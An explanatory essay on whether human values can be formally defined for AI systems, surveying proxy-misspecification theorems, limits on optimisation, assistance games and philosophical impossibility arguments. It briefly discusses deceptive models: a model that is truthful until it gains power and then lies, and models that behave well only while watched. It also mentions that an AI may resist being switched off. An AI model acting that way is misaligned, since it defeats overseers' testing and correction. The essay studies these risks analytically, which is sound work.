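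Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and the ranking may have gaps. The argument therefore still works for someone whose values don't fit on a single scale, like the woman who can't rank law and music.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it should explain. Once we know that the machine will reduce beauty to nothing, the only question left is whether a world without beauty would be worse than this one, and the condition states that it would. That is a judgement no theorem can establish, and a person who really defined value as happiness would disagree with it. Often the judgement is easy, though. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. Hardly anyone would call its research more successful if it published a thousand papers of no significance.

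The results also describe only where the process ends, and Neth accepts that they don't show how soon the harm begins.

### One misjudged state

A proxy can go wrong without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an agent, check how often its values disagree with people's, and deploy it if disagreements are rare enough. The paper calls a proxy *catastrophic* if the world's value to people falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit.

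In the first model, the world has a finite number of states, N. People and the agent both score each state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. The agent passes the check if it misjudges no more than a share β of the states. If people give no state a perfect 1 and don't score all states the same, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β ≥ 1/N, meaning the check allows at least one misjudged state.

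Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People want both trains to go straight on. A turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but still causes a crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and an agent that caused a crash by being wrong about just one of them would pass a check that tolerated one error in a million.

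A catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about more states when people consider some states perfect. If people give k states a score of 1, and use at least three different scores overall, the proxy must give wrong scores to at least k + 1 states. It must score every perfect state too low and the worst state too high, because otherwise the agent might choose a perfect state. If people scored "both go straight" as 1, the proxy would have to be wrong about at least two of the four states. This minimum would not apply if they scored it 0.99.

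The second model has a continuous range of states, and values change without sudden jumps. To pass, a proxy must be within α of people's values on all but a share of sampled states smaller than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small α and β are. Roughly, they take people's real values and add a spike at the worst state, thin enough to fall within the exempted share. If the check allowed no exceptions, the agent could lose at most 2α, as in the guarantee for small errors everywhere.

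In the third model, the agent values everything people value and counts more of each as better, but it may weigh them differently than people do. It ends up in a Pareto-optimal state, where nothing people value can improve without something else they value getting worse. Cross and colleagues show that, if the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the Pareto-optimal state that people like least. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. So a complete list of what people value is not enough without the right trade-offs.

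### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues point out that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. It would be strange for training to happen to produce a function that matches people's values everywhere except for a spike at the worst state. To estimate how likely a catastrophic proxy is, one would need to know the probability that training produces each proxy. Simple functions may be more probable, but what counts as simple depends on the programming language, which was also a difficulty for Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

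The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation. Cross and colleagues describe a gradual kind, in which every state starts out equally likely and an agent of power k multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × its value to the agent), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the railway agent, this gives:

| Power, k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
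| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

An agent with the right values and a power of 10 would average 0.87. The weak agent does little damage because it hardly distinguishes a crash, at 1.0, from two trains going straight, at 0.9.

### How much a developer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider only objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

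Let r\* be the reward function that expresses what the developer really wants and r̂ the one the agent maximises. If the agent's average performance is to reach a safety threshold V, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V ‖ b),

where

d(V ‖ b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

Here I(r\*; r̂) is the information, in bits, that r̂ contains about r\*. The baseline term b reflects how well things would go if the agent maximised a reward function unrelated to the developer's wishes. It is the average result plus half the standard deviation, for the best such function. The *attainability* p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

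The formula divides by p because the developer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. Suppose there are a million groups of outcomes, and the agent will be able to reach only one of them. An objective that picks out a good outcome in only one group will almost certainly be useless. To be safe, it has to pick out good outcomes in most of the groups, and d(V ‖ b) is roughly the information needed for each group.

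Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

d(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. That is less than many photographs. It is more demanding if the developer relies on people choosing between pairs of answers, because each choice supplies at most one bit, so she would need at least 2.3 million of them. The figure is also only a minimum, and an objective with that much information could still be unsafe.

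Other values give very different answers:

| Threshold | Baseline term | Attainability | Information needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 29 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be too large to meet. For a coding agent, they treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. At a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives a terabyte per outcome only if the baseline term is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Good outcomes might be that rare among all possible records, since nearly all long strings of data are gibberish, but a developer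 can exclude gibberish in one sentence.

The theorem doesn't allow for such a sentence, because it treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent. An agent that learned that people like a world with a thousand libraries would learn nothing about a world with a thousand and one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version that sorts outcomes into cells. An agent that learns the reward of one outcome then knows the reward of everything in its cell, but nothing about other cells. The same formula applies, except that p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell.

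They argue that this barely helps, assuming that similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible. Their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that each cell contains a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. Then a cell has about a 63% chance of containing at least one possible outcome, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, but neither theorem determines where.

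The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what turns out to be possible. People usually form their values by living in the world, so they tend to want things that someone could bring about, such as food, company and rest. An objective that covered mainly those things could need much less information.

### Limiting the optimiser

If strong optimisation turns small errors into large ones, developers could make the optimisation weaker. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work in their model. Their agent is rewarded for a high score but penalised for straying from a baseline, which is the best policy one could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or people's wishes. However little information the objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit, optimised at some strength, lets the agent do better on average than the baseline. The only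 condition is that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. This theorem, which they call *Goldilocks' law*, doesn't show how to find the right strength.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, and concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. The argument is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't establish how early, because it is hard to set a limit without knowing where harm starts.

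Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* limits optimisation in a different way. It ranks the available actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives Taylor's motivating example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser picks any given action at most 1/q times as often as a purely random choice would, so if a share β of the actions is misjudged, it picks one of them with a probability of at most β/q. This limit helps little at the junction with two switches, where an agent that picks from the top half of the four states still causes a crash half the time. With 20 switches and one misjudged crash, an agent that picks from the top 1% causes it about once in 10,000 attempts, whereas a maximiser causes it every time. A check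 that is useless for a maximiser can therefore protect people from a quantiliser, and Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind.

The protection depends on the random choice being fairly safe to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the random choice to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, but asks how to estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. If one bad action could do enormous harm, even a chance of one in 10,000 may be too high. Quantilisers also give up the best actions along with the worst. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the loss of performance to make them a poor choice, because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere, not just where the score is wrong.

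Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would rather correct the proxy than weaken the optimiser. In their model, a person can update the proxy at regular intervals so that it tracks the attributes that currently matter most and least to her, while the machine holds everything else constant. If she does, the world converges to its best possible state. Neth replies that the person would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if she could do that, she wouldn't need a proxy.

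Neth prefers the less demanding rule of stopping the machine when things start to get worse. In the example with happiness and beauty, suppose the machine starts at (2, 2) and lowers beauty only when it has to. It first reaches (4, 2), where utility is 6. Utility then falls to 4.25. Someone who stopped the machine at (4, 2) would get about three-quarters of the possible gain without writing down the true utility function.

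She would still have to notice the decline, which Neth admits is hard, because the harm may appear late or have a cause other than the machine. An AI system may also resist being switched off. And she needs some sense of better and worse that doesn't come from the proxy. If she had adopted happiness as her *definition* of value, she would see no reason to stop at (4, 2), because by that definition things would still be improving.

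## Whether one argument can cover every definition

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that no formal definition of what people value can succeed, however many times it is repaired. Someone who defined value as happiness could add beauty to the definition, but the new version would probably miss something else. Showing that every definition fails requires an argument that also covers definitions nobody has written yet.

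### From doubting each to rejecting all

People can sensibly doubt almost any definition of value, so Moore's open question seems to cover them all. But such doubt doesn't show that a definition is wrong, because people can also doubt things that are true. *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes Jackson's comparison with adding up a hundred numbers, where someone can sensibly wonder whether her total is right even when it is.

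Showing that each definition is *probably* false would not rule them all out either. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, any given ticket will probably lose, but one of them still wins.

A history of refuted definitions is better evidence, but the refutations have little in common. Choices mislead when people hold false beliefs, ratings mislead when work has hidden faults, and informed wishes depend on how the person is informed. Even if every definition has some fault, it doesn't follow that they all share one. Logicians call this faulty inference a *quantifier shift*. It is like concluding that someone is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), the philosopher Elliott Sober accuses Hume of the same mistake about learning from experience. Every such inference relies on some assumption about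 the world, but Hume supposed that they all rely on the same one, that nature is uniform. Past failures are a reason to be pessimistic about the next definition, but a general proof has to show that every definition has a fault.

### Armstrong's regress

Stuart Armstrong thinks any attempt to choose between definitions faces the same problem. To find out what a person values, we can watch what she chooses, ask her, notice what she regrets, or work out what she would want under better conditions. In everyday life, these methods give roughly the same answer. For example, someone who regrets a choice usually complains about it and avoids repeating it.

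Armstrong compares the methods to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are so closely linked there that people can tell the weather from any one of them. When it rains on a warm day, the readings conflict. A powerful AI system could put people in situations as unfamiliar to them as rain is to this town. People would want some of these situations, such as a world without severe poverty. If a person's choices, statements and regrets then conflict, someone has to decide which to follow. Armstrong argues that the right one is whichever best matches the person's values, and that nobody can identify it without a theory of what values are.

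The methods also fail in ordinary life. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox tried to lose baseball games, witnesses lie in court, and people pay to be frightened by films. We are good at spotting such exceptions, but nobody has turned that skill into an exact rule. If we use human judgement to correct each method, we have to decide whose judgement to use and under what conditions.

Armstrong concludes that researchers should look for a better theory of values, not that they can't find one. But any such theory is another candidate definition. If two theories disagree about a strange case, choosing between them seems to require a third theory.

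A reader objected that the simulated people in Christiano's formula could develop the theory themselves and guard against any failure we can foresee. Armstrong replied that they might notice a problem only after it had changed them. He added that because we can already describe how such a scheme might go wrong, its output can't be the definition of human values.

Scientists have escaped similar regresses. The reading on a water thermometer would fall as the temperature rose from 0°C to 4°C, because water shrinks as it warms over that range. People could tell that the water thermometer was wrong without a complete theory of temperature, because mercury, alcohol and air all expand over the same range. A later theory explained why each substance behaves as it does. People might come to trust a theory of values in the same way, if it explained why choices, statements and regrets usually agree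 and why horror films are an exception.

This works only if there is a correct answer for the theory to give. A person's present values may not settle what she would value in a very strange world, and then somebody has to decide. But Armstrong's regress is about how we could *justify* a definition. Someone who guessed the correct definition would still have it, even if she couldn't show it was correct.

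### Vague targets

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that any ethical theory can be precise and principled and also give acceptable answers to every dilemma. He calls this *moral indefinability*, and says he is only moderately confident of the details. One of his reasons is that many concepts have vague boundaries. Everyone knows roughly what a table is, but nobody can say exactly what separates tables from desks, or from a big flat rock on stilts. Ngo thinks contentment and boredom, which matter a great deal in ethics, are vague in the same way.

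A concept's vague boundaries don't make a definition of it incomplete. Suppose an exact definition of "table" includes a particular rock, and there is no fact about whether that rock is a table. The definition is more exact than the concept, but it has left nothing out. Aristotle warned against such excess precision in ethics, where he thought generalisations hold only for the most part, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* notes.

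Extra exactness is often harmless. A country can set its voting age at 18 although people mature gradually. It is riskier in a system that maximises a score. If a definition of happiness includes some very simple simulated minds that are borderline cases, the system may fill the world with them because they take few resources to make.

Ngo's other reason is that our moral intuitions may be inconsistent when applied to new questions, because they evolved to help our ancestors coordinate, under pressures that sometimes conflicted. For example, many people think it is fine not to have children, but that it would be terrible if humanity died out, even if only because nobody had children. A theory could include one principle for when few lives are at stake and another for when many are, but any dividing line would look arbitrary.

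If two judgements really are inconsistent, no consistent theory can agree with both. But at least one of them must be false, so a theory that contradicts it may be correct. The conflict is less of a problem if the aim is only to describe what a person values, because she may care about both things. An accurate description would include both, even though it would not determine what she should do.

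### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines three difficulties into a general case against writing a fixed description of values for an AI system to optimise.

The first is the *is-ought gap*, Hume's observation that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Spizzirri argues that a person's choice between two chatbot answers could express a deep conviction, a whim or an attempt to influence the chatbot, and that more data about choices can't establish what she ought to have chosen. That is true, but a definition of what she *values* only has to distinguish these explanations. They differ in facts about her mind, so the definition doesn't have to derive an "ought" from facts.

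The second difficulty is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A definition can allow for this by leaving some options unranked. Spizzirri replies that a system still has to choose between those options. But the person whose values are being defined has to choose between them too, so this doesn't make the definition inaccurate.

Spizzirri calls the third difficulty the *extended frame problem*. The original frame problem was how a reasoning system works out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In Spizzirri's version, AI systems change the world so much that the concepts in a definition no longer have one clear meaning. For instance, developers might train an assistant to get a user's consent, meaning her explicit approval. As she comes to trust the assistant, she approves things she would never have approved without that relationship.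 It now matters whether "consent" means explicit approval or a choice free of manipulation, but the developers' definition doesn't distinguish the two.

This is a good argument against a fixed *list* of what counts as consent. But a fixed rule can give different results over time, just as "today's price of gold" refers to a different price each day. A definition might refer to whatever the user would count as consent once she understood how the assistant had won her trust. Spizzirri would answer that somebody has to specify this procedure, and that it may also go out of date. It may, but showing that it does would require a separate argument for each procedure.

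Spizzirri objects only to *closed* specifications, which no longer change in response to the process they govern. A system is closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if it goes on learning. Regular retraining doesn't avoid closure, because the system optimises for a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri would prefer an *open* specification, which stays connected to people's moral reasoning as it changes. But an exact statement of this connection would be another formal definition, and without one it is hard to tell whether a system has the connection. Spizzirri accepts that "open specification" may look like a placeholder for a solution.

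Spizzirri also argues that the three difficulties reinforce one another. A developer might respond to Berlin by giving a system several objectives, but data about choices can't determine how much each objective matters, and the meaning of the objectives may change once people use the system. Spizzirri acknowledges that this shows only that the *known* remedies fail, and calls the prediction that every fixed specification will fail "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty".

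### Arvan's impossibility claim

The philosopher Marcus Arvan claims to have proved that researchers can never know that a model is aligned. In a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. Every test before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but a later one would work equally well. Arvan argues that infinitely many such rules fit any set of test results, so testing can never show which one a model has learned. According to Smart and colleagues' summary of his academic paper, he also concludes that a model that appears aligned is always far more likely than not to diverge later.

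Arvan's argument concerns what a system has learned, so it would apply equally to a system trained on a perfect definition of human values. Even if he were right, then, he would not have shown that human values lack a definition.

The argument also seems to rule out learning anything from experience. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the example of a function with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. If we know its output for three inputs, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) still fit, and for any fourth input, equally many of them give each possible output. If all these functions were equally likely, we could learn nothing about the fourth output from the first three. Similarly, "bread is nourishing until next Tuesday and poisonous afterwards" fits every meal anyone has eaten. Arvan's own remedy is to manage AI as we manage people, with police,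 armies and social incentives, but we also have only finite evidence that those work.

Dishonest rules can greatly outnumber the honest one without being likely. Suppose the honest rule has probability 1/2, the first dishonest rule 1/4, the second 1/8, and so on. There are infinitely many dishonest rules, but their total probability is only 1/2. If the honest rule had probability 0.99, they would share the remaining 0.01. The real probabilities depend on which rules training tends to produce, so counting rules can't determine them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives a framework for studying when a system that learns from some proxies for a goal will also do well on other proxies. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the proxies are related, and people still have to specify meaningful requirements.

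Arvan's point about deception is stronger. Unlike bread, language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and "behave well while people are watching" is a simple rule. This is a good reason to distrust test results, but it rests on evidence about these models, not on the number of rules that fit the results.

Other impossibility results also assume that somebody has already defined the goal. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from a set of safe behaviours and examines whether an algorithm could decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour belongs to that set. By Rice's theorem, a standard result, no algorithm can, unless the set contains every computable behaviour or none. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi proves that when there are enough people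 and AI systems, or enough objectives, they can't reach approximate agreement without using a lot of resources. This limits how efficiently they can agree, but it doesn't limit what anyone can define.

### Jackson's list

Frank Jackson gives an argument that a correct definition must exist, at least in a very thin sense. It starts from the idea that value *supervenes* on descriptive facts, meaning that there can be no difference in value without some other difference. "Descriptive" here means expressible without ethical words, so the facts include what people feel and want. Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, state the idea for whole possible worlds: if two worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically. In the simplified version that Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, gives for right acts, the argument runs:

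1. Take any possible right act and describe it completely without ethical words, including its relations to everything else in its world. Call this description D₁.
2. Any other act that fits D₁ is also right. Otherwise two acts would differ ethically without differing in any other way.
3. Do the same for every other possible right act, giving D₂, D₃ and so on.
4. Join the descriptions into one condition: "D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …".
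5. Every right act meets this condition, and every act that meets it is right.

The condition is therefore coextensive with rightness. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that this requires stronger and more doubtful claims than Jackson's claim about whole worlds. For instance, two acts in the *same* world might be descriptively identical but differ in rightness. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, report that Jackson also relies on a principle that rules this out. The principle is plausible, because anyone who called only one of two such acts right would have to explain what made the difference.

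A similar argument applies to what a person values. It assumes only that two people whose values differ must also differ in some way in their minds, bodies, histories or surroundings. Suppose three facts alone determine whether the late-night viewer values sleep at a given moment: whether she is tired, whether she has work tomorrow and whether the next video is any good. There are eight combinations of these facts. However irregular her values are, we could define them by listing the combinations in which she values sleep.

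Anyone who claims that every formal definition must give a wrong verdict somewhere therefore has to reject supervenience or exclude such lists.

Jackson also concludes that rightness *is* the descriptive property. He argues that properties that go together in every possible case are the same property, though he and Pettit accept that coextension alone doesn't prove this. Critics reply that having three equal sides and having three equal angles are different properties, although every triangle with one has the other. McNaughton and Rawling argue that if Anne has a reason to read to Betty *because* it would please them both, then being a reason and giving pleasure can't be the same property. These objections matter to anyone who wants to know what value is, but coextension is enough for a definition that only has to give the right result in every possible case.

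### From existence to finding

Jackson's list would be too long for a developer to use. If the viewer's values depended on 300 yes-or-no facts instead of three, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* calls the claim that rightness matches such a list the "monstrous entailment thesis". Critics object that the list explains nothing and that nobody could use it.

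If there are infinitely many possible situations, the list may need an infinitely long sentence, and there may be no procedure for generating its entries, as Brandom points out in his notes on Jackson. We can number all the finite rules 1, 2, 3 and so on, but we can't number all the ways of dividing infinitely many situations into valued and not valued, so most of those divisions have no finite rule. Neither this counting argument nor Jackson's argument settles whether human values have one.

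In 2000, Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith argued that moral words must follow some descriptive pattern, because people learn them from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. John McDowell had suggested that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already understands the moral words. McNaughton and Rawling compare this pattern to what tin openers have in common. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so nothing in physics groups tin openers together. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of the view that moral words follow no natural pattern.

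People can judge new cases with finite brains, which suggests that something finite produces their judgements. But a definition based on a model of a person's brain, like Christiano's, would again define her values by approval or idealised preference.

Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, explains why Jackson's argument doesn't help anyone find a better definition. Chemists studied water, discovered what all samples of it have in common, and concluded that "water" and "H2O" apply to the same things. Jackson instead starts by constructing a condition that applies to all and only right acts, which he can do without learning what those acts have in common.

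### The checking problem

Suppose someone proposes a short rule for what people value. To test it, we check it against cases where we think we know what someone values. But that knowledge comes from people's choices, statements and considered judgements, each of which could itself be used to define what people value.

If we trust people's judgements whenever they conflict with the rule, those judgements are in effect our definition and the rule only summarises them. If we sometimes trust the rule instead, we need a reason to think the judgement was mistaken, and that reason usually comes from other judgements. Critics have the same difficulty, because a counterexample counts against the rule only if the judgement behind it is right.

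People trust calculators despite a similar circularity. Engineers first checked calculators against sums done by hand, and now most people trust a calculator over their own arithmetic. But anyone who doubts a long addition can check it step by step, and people agree on what each step should be. Rechecking an answer about values means asking people again, perhaps after more thought, and they may disagree about which answer counts.

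Nobody can check every case. If a developer knows what the viewer values in only five of the eight combinations, each of the other three could go either way, so eight different rules still fit. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that the viewer's values follow some pattern. The five known cases can still refute a bad rule, though, so it is easier to show that a definition is wrong than that it is right.

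### What a proof like Tarski's would need

Alfred Tarski proved a result about truth that does cover every definition of a certain kind. As MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, explains, it applies under very general conditions and shows that nobody can define truth for the sentences of a language within that language. For arithmetic, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some formula, T, picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. (Arithmetic can describe its own sentences if we give each one a code number.)
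2. For any such formula, we can construct a sentence L that is true if and only if T does *not* pick out L.
3. If T picks out L, then L is false. If T doesn't pick out L, then L is true. Either way, T is wrong about L.

A similar proof about values would need an exact class of candidate definitions, a case for each definition that depends on that definition's verdict, and a principle about values that guarantees the verdict is wrong. Tarski had such a principle for truth: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Nobody appears to have supplied one for human values.

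A contrary person can limit what a machine can correctly announce about her wants without making those wants indefinable. Suppose Dora wants tea if and only if a machine announces that she doesn't. Whatever the machine announces about whether she wants tea will be wrong. But an unpublished definition can still give the correct verdict if it takes the announcement into account. If the machine announces that she wants tea, for example, the definition can give the verdict that she doesn't.

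Spizzirri describes a 2026 argument by Szasz that comes closer to covering every definition. Szasz proves that for certain open-ended tasks, no algorithm can always decide whether a system has achieved what someone intended. But a condition can have an exact definition even if no algorithm can always decide whether it holds. For example, "this program eventually stops" is exact, although Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Szasz also argues that if no finite description can fully capture a task, no finite description of forbidden behaviour can match the intention behind it. To apply this to values, someone would first have to show that no finite description can fully capture them, which is the point in dispute.

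Even a successful proof of this kind might leave another way to define values. Tarski's theorem, for example, doesn't prevent mathematicians from defining arithmetic truth in a richer language, such as set theory.

### Keeping the objective uncertain

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed in 2016 that an AI system should not start with a fixed objective. In an *assistance game*, the system tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what she does. Russell argues that this uncertainty gives the system a reason to let people correct it.

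Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to cancel a user's subscription. It thinks there is an 80% chance that canceling would be worth 5 to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth −10. If it cancels without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and she always answers correctly, the expected value is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it asks. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 4 − 6e, which is still better than not asking if e is below 1/3.

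The assistant has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that she wants to cancel, acting at once is worth 4.85 and asking is worth 4.95 − 5.05e, so it asks only if e, the chance that she answers wrongly, is below about 2%. This is sensible if the assistant is right about her, but its confidence depends on the model it uses to interpret her behaviour. A model that treats every click as a considered choice could make it very confident about something false.

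The developers therefore still have to specify which utility functions are possible and how a person's behaviour relates to her utility function. Spizzirri objects that the system is uncertain which utility function she has but assumes that she has one. If she can't rank two careers, more evidence won't help the system find a utility function that fits her. An assistance game lets the developers postpone choosing a particular utility function, but it commits them in advance to a view of what values are like and what counts as evidence of them.

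Postponing the choice can still be a good idea, because a system that asks before it acts can avoid serious mistakes even if nobody ever finds a complete definition. The protection is stronger if people can also correct the model that interprets their answers, including its assumption that they have a utility function. But they then have to judge whether each correction is an improvement, and the system can't judge this for them using the model they are trying to correct.
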